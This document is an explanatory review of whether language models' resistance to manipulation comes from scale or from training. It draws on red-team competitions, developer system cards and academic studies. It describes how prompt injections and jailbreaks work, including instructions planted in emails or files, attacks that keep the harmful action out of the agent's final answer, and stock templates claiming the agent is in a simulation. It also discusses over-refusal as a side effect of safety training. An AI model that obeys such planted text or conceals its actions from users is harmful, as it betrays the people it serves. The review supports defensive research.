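# Is Resistance to Manipulation in Language Models a Product of Scale or of Training?

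## What the question asks and how resistance is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies now build these models into assistants that read email, search the web and operate software, and people have found many ways to talk, trick or pressure them into acting against their instructions. Some models resist this far better than others. The dispute is over whether resistance develops as models get larger and more capable, or whether developers have to train it in.

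In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that: training to follow instructions, training on people's preferences between answers, safety training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Developers can also make a small model by distillation, which trains it (the student) to imitate the outputs or output probabilities of another, usually larger model (the teacher).

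A "larger" model usually means one with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, but scale also covers the amount of training data and compute. These tend to grow together, but not always. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, for similar training compute. Anyone claiming that resistance "comes with scale" therefore needs to specify which kind of scale.

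### Three kinds of manipulation

Manipulation covers any input meant to make a model act against its instructions, its developer's policies or the evidence. A jailbreak is a user's prompt written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model has been trained not to write insults, a user might ask for a scene in a play where one character insults another, hoping the model will comply because the scene is fictional.

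A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the ones a model should obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example. A developer sets up a model to pick out the verbs in the text it receives, and the text contains an order to become a greeting bot and say howdy. The model should treat the order as more text and list its verbs. An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is hidden in content the model reads, such as a web page it finds while looking up a basketball score.

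Wallace and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by their targets. A jailbreak targets behaviour that safety training put into the model, and often contradicts nothing said earlier in the conversation. An injection targets the application built on top of the model. To withstand an injection, the model needs to rank whose instructions take priority. The instruction hierarchy is a trained ranking that puts the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and last any text that arrives through a tool.

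A user can apply social pressure without any trick. For example, a user asks for seven times eight, and the model answers 56. The user replies that the answer is 54 and that they teach mathematics. If the model then agrees, it shows sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user's stated view regardless of the evidence.

### Capability and disposition

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A more familiar word for propensity is disposition. Two models might both answer the verb-finding task with "howdy" for different reasons. The first cannot tell the planted order from the rest of its instructions. The second always answers correctly when asked separately whether the text contains an order that conflicts with its task, yet it still says "howdy". Only the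 first model lacks a capability.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026) observed something close to the second case in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. They told Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and then, after some harmless conversation, had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, but never after eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the request broke an earlier instruction, or whether its own answer had, it was right almost every time. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the conflict, but weaker evidence that it had done so while answering, since it is easier to answer a direct question about a conflict than to notice one unprompted.

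The two notions also differ in their mathematics. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong shape for a propensity, and multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

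P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency and A is a constant that sets the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ is between b_low and b_high, so both too little and too much of the tendency reduce the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list sycophancy among the propensities, but their experiments concern other traits, such as risk aversion.

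A hill-shaped curve, with the best behavior at a moderate level of wariness, describes resistance to manipulation rather well. A model that is not wary enough obeys planted instructions, while one that is too wary ignores reasonable requests, such as a customer asking a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish. If resistance is largely a disposition, there is no obvious reason for size alone to give a model the right amount of wariness.

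### Two meanings of "emerges"

People who say that resistance emerges with scale may mean that it appears without anyone training for it, or that it appears abruptly at some model size. These claims are independent, because an ability could develop gradually without dedicated training or appear abruptly because of it.

The paper by Wei and colleagues contains both. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and notes that pretraining did not explicitly include the tasks. Its graphs also show OpenAI's GPT-3 models scoring near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improving sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that defining emergence by such graphs wrongly suggests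 that only sudden improvements count as emergent.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come largely from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and p improves smoothly with size. If the test gives credit only when all five digits are right, the score is roughly p⁵. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size.

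Wei and colleagues had already observed that missing partial credit cannot fully explain the jumps, because they also occur on classification tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point even under continuous scoring, once pretraining loss (the model's average prediction error) falls low enough. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. At some sizes, the models split into one cluster that had learned the skill and another that had not, even under a continuous metric, while the share that succeeded grew gradually with size. So some jumps are real, but the size at which one training run jumps may be partly luck. Most of this evidence comes from toy tasks, with a supporting test on language models of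 up to 1.5 billion parameters. It is still a reason for caution about any trend based on one model per size, which is how nearly all studies of resistance have to work.

Abruptness matters for forecasting because a sudden change is hard to predict from small models. The dispute over scale and training concerns the other meaning, that a property appears without training for it.

### What each hypothesis predicts

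If resistance is a capability, it should rise with model size under any training recipe, even one with no safety training. Small models should stay easy to manipulate however carefully their developers train them. It should also be hard to remove resistance from a large model without damaging its other abilities.

If resistance is a disposition, two models of the same size should differ widely in resistance when their training recipes differ. A modest amount of further training should be enough to add or remove it. Size should matter little when the training recipe is held fixed.

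There is also an interaction hypothesis, in which training produces the resistance and the model's ability determines how far it generalises. If this is right, larger models would show no reliable advantage without safety training. With the same safety training, they would need fewer examples or would better resist held-out attacks, which are kinds of attack not included in that training.

Telling these hypotheses apart requires controlled comparisons. One design changes the training recipe and keeps the model the same. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions, and the rate at which it withstood human attackers who adapted to its answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This gain is hard to reconcile with a pure capability account, because the model did not grow. The result does not test the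 interaction hypothesis, because the study used only one size and cannot show how a smaller model would have responded to the same training. Testing that hypothesis requires a model family, meaning models of several sizes from one developer and generation, trained by similar recipes. Comparing the flagship products of rival companies settles very little, because size, data and recipe all differ at once.

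Post-training, however, shapes capabilities as well as dispositions. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes post-training as a growing focus of efforts to improve capabilities. Training against injections might teach a model to spot them, to disregard them, or both. Evidence that resistance had to be trained in therefore does not prove that it is only a disposition.

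### Attack success rate

Resistance is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An ASR means little without the number of attempts allowed. ASR per attempt is the share of single tries that succeed, while ASR within k attempts is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k tries.

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

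1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (k), all of them fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The last column of the table also shows how the argument about metrics applies to attacks. In a hypothetical model family, each step up in size cuts the attack success rate per attempt tenfold, which is a regular improvement. Over 100 attempts, however, the smallest model looks defenceless, the middle one partly resistant and the largest fairly secure, so someone could wrongly conclude that resistance emerged at a threshold.

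In two sets of published figures, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Anthropic's model by the security firm Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, where the formula gives about 38% and 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula gives 38%.

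The likely reason is that some goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose 10 goals out of 100 succeed one time in ten and the other 90 never succeed. The average is 1% per attempt, but the success rate within 100 attempts is about 10%, not 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own success probability. For large N, the success rate within N attempts is then approximately 1 − C · N^(−α), where C is a constant and α is small when many requests almost never succeed. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made simple random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt and better by the fifteenth. The formula that gives 63% also fails when an attacker learns from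 each failure, since later attempts may be stronger than earlier ones.

Repeating a request can raise the measured success rate, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, without using a jailbreak. Their AI judge counted no successes when they took one response per request. When they took 100, it counted a success for half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent.

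Developers have no common unit for measuring resistance to manipulation. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. Comparing these results would give almost no indication of which model resists better.

### Weakness and refusal can both pass for resistance

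An attack may fail because the model is not capable enough to carry it out. Nguyen and colleagues tried translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked 96.0% of the time across three small models. When an AI judge looked for a specific and convincing answer, the success rate was 2.7%. For one of the models, Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Those responses count as successful attacks under the first measure and as resistance under the second, but neither measure shows what the model would have done if it had understood the request. Similarly, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that lacks the skill to finish its user's task may also lack the skill to finish an attacker's.

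Low ability can also make a model look less resistant than it is. A spam filter that mislabels an email under attack might have mislabelled it anyway. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, therefore count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack. Guo and colleagues keep their tasks easy for a similar reason, so that a failure to produce the required format is not mistaken for obeying the wrong person. Neither precaution detects a model that seems resistant only because it is too weak to do what the attacker wants. To detect this, testers would have to check whether the model can do the attacker's task when a legitimate user asks for it. Without this check, small models look more resistant than they are, and any real benefit of size is harder to see.

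Training can seem more effective than it is if the model simply learns to refuse too much. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that never followed instructions from less trusted sources would be safe from injections but much less useful. A model can learn this shortcut during reinforcement learning, for instance by refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues tested for it with prompts that mention a password and state that it is not confidential, so that refusing counts as a failure. GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of their over-refusal tests before training and all of them afterwards, but the training had included similar tasks. Prompts adapted from a separate benchmark, TensorTrust, were a better check, and there the pass rate went from 91% to 90%. In ordinary chat, the trained model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, so the extra resistance may have made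 its chat responses slightly worse.

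## Do more capable frontier models resist better?

Among frontier models (the most capable of their time), the more capable ones resist manipulation slightly better on average, but which company trained a model seems to matter more. Most of the evidence comes from two public competitions in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The companies rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers compare these models by their scores on ability tests. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the effect of size.

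### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran for four weeks in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could argue with the agent directly or plant instructions in the data it read.

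Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these got an agent to break its rules, an attack success rate (ASR) of about 3.4% per attempt. The published average is higher, at 12.7%, apparently because it counts sessions, which can contain several attempts. Planted instructions had an ASR of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Every model broke its rules on every kind of behaviour that participants targeted.

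To compare models on equal terms, Gray Swan's team picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. More capable models tended to fall for fewer attacks, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores better on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly more resistant. o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance.

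The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' resistance to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It finds an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a second Gray Swan competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The attacker controlled a single item the agent would read during its task, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker plants text instructing the agent to mark a message about a contract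 deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios involving software tools, coding and computer screens. They succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, used here as a measure of capability, tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

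Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi K2. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because Kimi K2 cannot read images and so was not tested on the computer-screen scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

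### What a weak correlation can show

A p-value of 0.3 means that if capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would show a correlation at least as strong as −0.31 about 30% of the time. With 13 models, a correlation must be beyond about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold. The standard 95% confidence interval around −0.31 runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or mildly reversed. A study would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31, and even that assumes the models are independent of each other, which models from the same developer are not.

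The Arena therefore does not rule out an effect of capability. The other competition's R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in size, the same as in the Arena, although the attackers and most of the models were different. With so few models, such a close match is partly luck, but a weak relationship looks more likely than a strong one.

The narrow range of models is a bigger limitation. Frontier models are fairly similar in ability, and a correlation shrinks when one variable hardly changes. A competition among them could show almost no correlation between ability and resistance even if all of them resisted far better than a model a hundredth of their size.

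A single science test is also a crude measure of capability. Ren and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader one in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They take the scores of many models on many ability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale, so that z_ij is how far model i lies above or below the average on benchmark j. They then give each model a single capability score:

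c_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w_n z_in

The weights w spread the models out as widely as possible for a fixed total size of the weights. Statisticians call the resulting score the first principal component. Ren and colleagues then correlate this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title.

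This fixes the measure of capability but doesn't show whether capability causes resistance. The companies with the strongest models also tend to have the most money for safety training, and newer models benefit from progress in both capability and safety training. Capability could therefore correlate strongly with resistance without contributing to it. The correlation could also be weak even if capability helps, if some developers of strong models neglected safety.

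In the experience of the UK AI Security Institute's testers, the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the work and resources the company puts into them. They timed experts looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. But these were tests of whole systems, and companies had been adding separate monitoring programs as well as safety training. A monitor can block an attack that would have worked on the model alone. The institute also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it can read a language or code that its monitor cannot.

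### The trend inside one family

The link between capability and resistance looks stronger among models from the same developer. In the Arena, the ASR was 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller and less capable Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and less capable still. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier.

A trend like this can hold inside every family and still disappear when someone pools the families. Here are two invented developers with three models each:

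| | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, ability score | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Developer A, ASR | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Developer B, ability score | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Developer B, ASR | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |

Among each developer's models, ASR is 1.5 percentage points lower for every ten additional points of ability. Across all six models, however, the correlation is exactly zero, because B's models are both more capable and worse defended than A's. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar effect on the Arena's results because it has a high science score and the highest ASR.

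So the weak overall correlation does not refute the trend among the Claude models, but that trend is limited evidence. If capability made no difference, three models would still fall into the predicted order one time in six. The test conditions also differed, because Haiku reasoned before answering and the other two did not.

Part of Opus's lead also comes from the requirement that the attack stay hidden. Dziemian and colleagues found that when a model had taken the harmful action, its final answer also met the attacker's conditions 23.7% of the time for Opus, 37.1% for Sonnet and 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing each model's ASR by its share gives a rough rate for the harmful action alone of 2.1% for Opus, 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku. These rates are rough because a few scenarios checked only the action or only the answer. Haiku's ASR was 2.6 times Opus's, but on this estimate it took the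 harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. The rest of the gap reflects how often the models' answers revealed the attack, which matters to users but is different from resisting the instruction.

Safety effort can also vary within a model family. The UK AI Security Institute says some systems are better defended than others partly because companies choose which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards. If a developer gives its flagship more safety training than its cheaper model, the flagship will resist better even if size doesn't help. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how similarly Opus, Sonnet and Haiku were trained.

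### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Both competitions also tested whether an attack that works on one model works on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, was one of the easiest to break. Attacks that had worked on it never worked on Opus and worked on Sonnet 1% of the time.

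This lopsided pattern suggests that frontier models share many weaknesses and differ mainly in how strong an attack must be to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that get past strong safety training exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If greater capability removed such weaknesses, the strongest models should have been immune to at least the common templates, but the study found no such sharp divide between stronger and weaker models.

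In the 2025 challenge, the same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, despite their tenfold difference in size. Shared training methods would explain this overlap more easily than the idea that size makes a model resistant.

The reruns also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not competed. Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement is an artefact, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the older model but none developed against the newer one.

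### System cards from 2026

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the model was tested, Anthropic replaced the benchmark made from the 2025 challenge because Claude models had been at or near its maximum score for several releases. The new benchmark builds on the Arena, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Opus 5 had the lowest ASR of all the models tested, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, was at 16.5%, and OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model resisted better than the other two GPT-5.6 models.

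Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference could make the gap between Claude and the rest look smaller than it is. The card also compares four Claude models on three further tests, in which the attackers had refined their methods against these or earlier models. The figures below are for models that reasoned before answering and had no added safeguards.

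| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser use, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet. The order of the three newest models on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use is consistent with capability improving resistance, but their order in the browser test is not. In that test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, and at least one attack worked in 71 of the 129 environments, compared with 9 for Sonnet. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the three models in coding might be,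 since all of the rates are below 1%.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 had earlier reported the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Resistance evidently depends on the setting, and a model can be very hard to fool through a software tool but fairly easy to fool through a web page. If resistance were a by-product of general capability, it should carry over between settings better than this. Uneven training across settings is a more natural explanation, although the card does not give a cause.

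Attacks succeeded about a thirteenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, and about a ninth as often in browsing. Anthropic changed both its models' capability and their training between the two releases, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the drop.

The Gray Swan figures also allow another test of the formula for repeated independent attempts. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so 15 independent attempts should succeed at least once with probability

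1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The measured figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2%, would predict 2.2%. For Opus 4.8, a single-attempt rate of 0.5% predicts 7.2%, and the measured figure was 5.5%. The formula overestimates the risk for both models, as it did for those in the previous section, though by less. Fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded about as often as ten independent attempts would, probably because its failures cluster in a few scenarios. But at a rate of 0.2%, one pass through all 1,130 attacks would produce only two or three successes, so a single extra success would noticeably change the result.

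Later releases continue to improve against injections, but a newer and stronger model can still get worse at another defence. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two models, notes better resistance to indirect prompt injection. However, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

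### A wider range of sizes

System cards cover one company's products, and both competitions concentrated on frontier models. The benchmark *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested a wider range of 19 models, from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Each model worked as an agent that could run commands on an isolated computer. It had 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software, and the researchers hid one of 56 attacks in the files, settings or program output it would read.

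An AI judge read the transcript of each run and decided whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent, while automatic checks looked for actual damage, such as a stolen file or a changed password. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6% by the judge and 15.4% by the checks. Compared with human reviewers, the judge tended to miss compromised runs.

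The judge's ASR had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This is close to the result from both competitions, and again too weak to be significant with so few models. Size had no consistent effect within families either. Llama's ASR fell from 29.9% at 3 billion parameters to 22.0% at 8 billion, and Gemma 3's fell from 18.7% at 12 billion to 13.8% at 27 billion, but Qwen2.5's rose from 20.9% at 14 billion to 25.7% at 32 billion. GPT-5's ASR was 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, but it often mistook a planted instruction for a legitimate part of the job and carried that out too.

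The lowest ASR, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. Each run had a spending limit, and many of Sonnet's runs stopped early because they reached it.

The two scores also help distinguish models that resist an attack from those too weak to carry it out. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. It was influenced by 16.8% of attacks, but the checks found damage in only 7.5% of runs. For GPT-5, the rates of influence and damage were nearly equal. Weak agents often seem to start obeying an attacker but fail to complete what the attacker wants.

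The same pattern appears in the full table of results. For the 18 models with a score on unattacked tasks, the share of those tasks completed has almost no correlation with the judge's ASR (about 0.07). Its correlation with the ASR from the automatic checks is about 0.46, just short of statistical significance. More capable agents may therefore be no easier to influence but do more damage when someone does influence them.

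INFUSE includes two experiments that changed something other than model size. In one, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues told five models to follow only the original task and ignore instructions found in files or output, and repeated this reminder after every step. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, the average ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five, had the lowest remaining rate, at 1.4%. Not every model ran the same tasks with and without the reminder, and some became worse at their ordinary work. Still, a model with 4 billion parameters could evidently disregard most of these attacks when told to.

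The other experiment compared ordinary Llama models with Meta-SecAlign, versions given extra training against prompt injection. The training cut the ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion. The larger model was, if anything, easier to attack before this training, but had the lower ASR afterwards. This is the pattern predicted by the interaction hypothesis, that size helps only once a model has had the right training. But the evidence comes from two models from slightly different Llama releases, and the margins of error for the two trained versions overlap.

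## What model size does without targeted safety training

Running the same attacks on many models from one family, all without safety training, would test the effect of size better than comparing the two Llama models.

### Classifiers of different sizes

Howe and colleagues ran this test on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia suits the test especially well because its developers trained every size on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so the models differ only in parameter count and, as a result, training compute.

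The researchers turned each model into a classifier. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, and then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a single task. These classifiers had no safety training. The main attack added ten tokens, which usually look like gibberish, to the end of a text. It used the model's internal calculations to search for tokens that would flip the model's answer. Attack success rate (ASR) here means the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack flipped the answer within a fixed amount of search.

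The effect of size depended on the task. When the classifiers judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive, the median ASR fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. When they judged which of two words was longer, size made no difference. On spam, larger models were easier to attack over part of the size range, as with a model of 6.7 billion parameters compared with one of 124 million.

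The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Larger models resisted somewhat better on the film reviews and when choosing the less harmful of two AI replies. They did no better on spam and showed no clear gain at picking the more helpful of two replies. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

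Changing the attack could reverse the effect of model size. One simple attack tried random tokens until something worked. With larger Pythia models, extra attempts helped this attack less on a password-comparison task but more on the word-length task.

Larger models have one dependable advantage, which is that attacking them takes more computation. Every attack in the study had to run the model many times, and each run uses more computation when the model is larger. The number of search rounds needed to break a model, however, rose with size among the Pythia models but stayed about the same among the Qwen2.5 models.

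Resistance did not improve with size on every task, as it should have if it were simply a capability that larger models gain. However, these models only chose between two labels, and the attacks were mostly strings of nonsense. A model's reaction to nonsense may be a poor predictor of its reaction to a clever argument or a forged instruction.

### The same attack on safety-trained models

Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-Instruct, the safety-trained chat version of the family, by attaching the same kind of suffix to harmful questions. This time ASR fell with each increase in model size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

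The researchers think the safety training explains the steadier trend, since larger models in their other experiments needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the chat models wrote full answers while the classifiers picked labels, so the task changed along with the training. A control without safety training would be hard to run because such a model rarely refuses harmful questions, which leaves few refusals for an attack to overcome.

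The scoring probably understates the benefit of size. Howe and colleagues counted only the harmful questions that a model had refused before any attack, which were about 56% of them for the smallest chat model and about 98% for the largest. The smallest model's score therefore left out the questions it was already answering, which were probably the hardest for it to recognise as harmful.

An older study with human attackers, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), found a similar split. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful output from models of three sizes. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, larger models were harder to attack. The trend was roughly flat for the other kinds, including plain pretrained models. Howe and colleagues describe the overall link with size as weak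 and note that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend.

### When larger models do worse

Some abilities that come with size can help an attacker. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes, including one on prompt injection.

The prompts in that task told the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences, and not to follow any instructions in them. Each prompt gave a few worked examples and then a sentence that was itself an order, such as to list the Seven Dwarfs. The correct response was to copy out the order like any other sentence.

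McKenzie and colleagues scored the models by their loss on the correct continuation:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct continuation)

A loss of 0 is perfect, and higher is worse. Loss was high in the smallest models, fell as training compute grew to about 10²¹ operations, and then rose again in every series of models. The rise began at a size between the GPT-3 models with 0.35 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

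McKenzie and colleagues suggest an explanation with three stages. The smallest models cannot do the copying task. Somewhat larger ones pick up the pattern from the examples and copy whatever comes next. Even larger models can recognise an order, so they start to obey the sentence they should be copying. The injection relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which improves with size.

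Further training did not necessarily help. Among the large models, the highest losses came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on human judgements of their answers. This training probably made the models more likely to follow instructions without teaching them whose instructions should take priority. The evidence against Anthropic's models is a little weaker, because they were designed for text laid out as a dialogue and the researchers did not use that format.

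Loss is also a poor measure of how often a model obeyed the planted order. If the probability of the correct word drops from 90% to 60%, loss rises almost fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model would still usually copy the sentence.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that these trends might not last. They ran the contest's eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then recovered on six tasks, and it improved with size on another. They still classed the other four, including prompt injection, as inverse scaling.

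They also repeated the test with one solved example added to each prompt. The probabilities in this table are e^(−loss), a kind of average across the prompts.

| PaLM model | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, standard prompt | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Probability of correct continuation | 74% | 17% | 11% | 18% |
| Loss, one solved example added | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of correct continuation | 90% | 45% | 30% | 67% |

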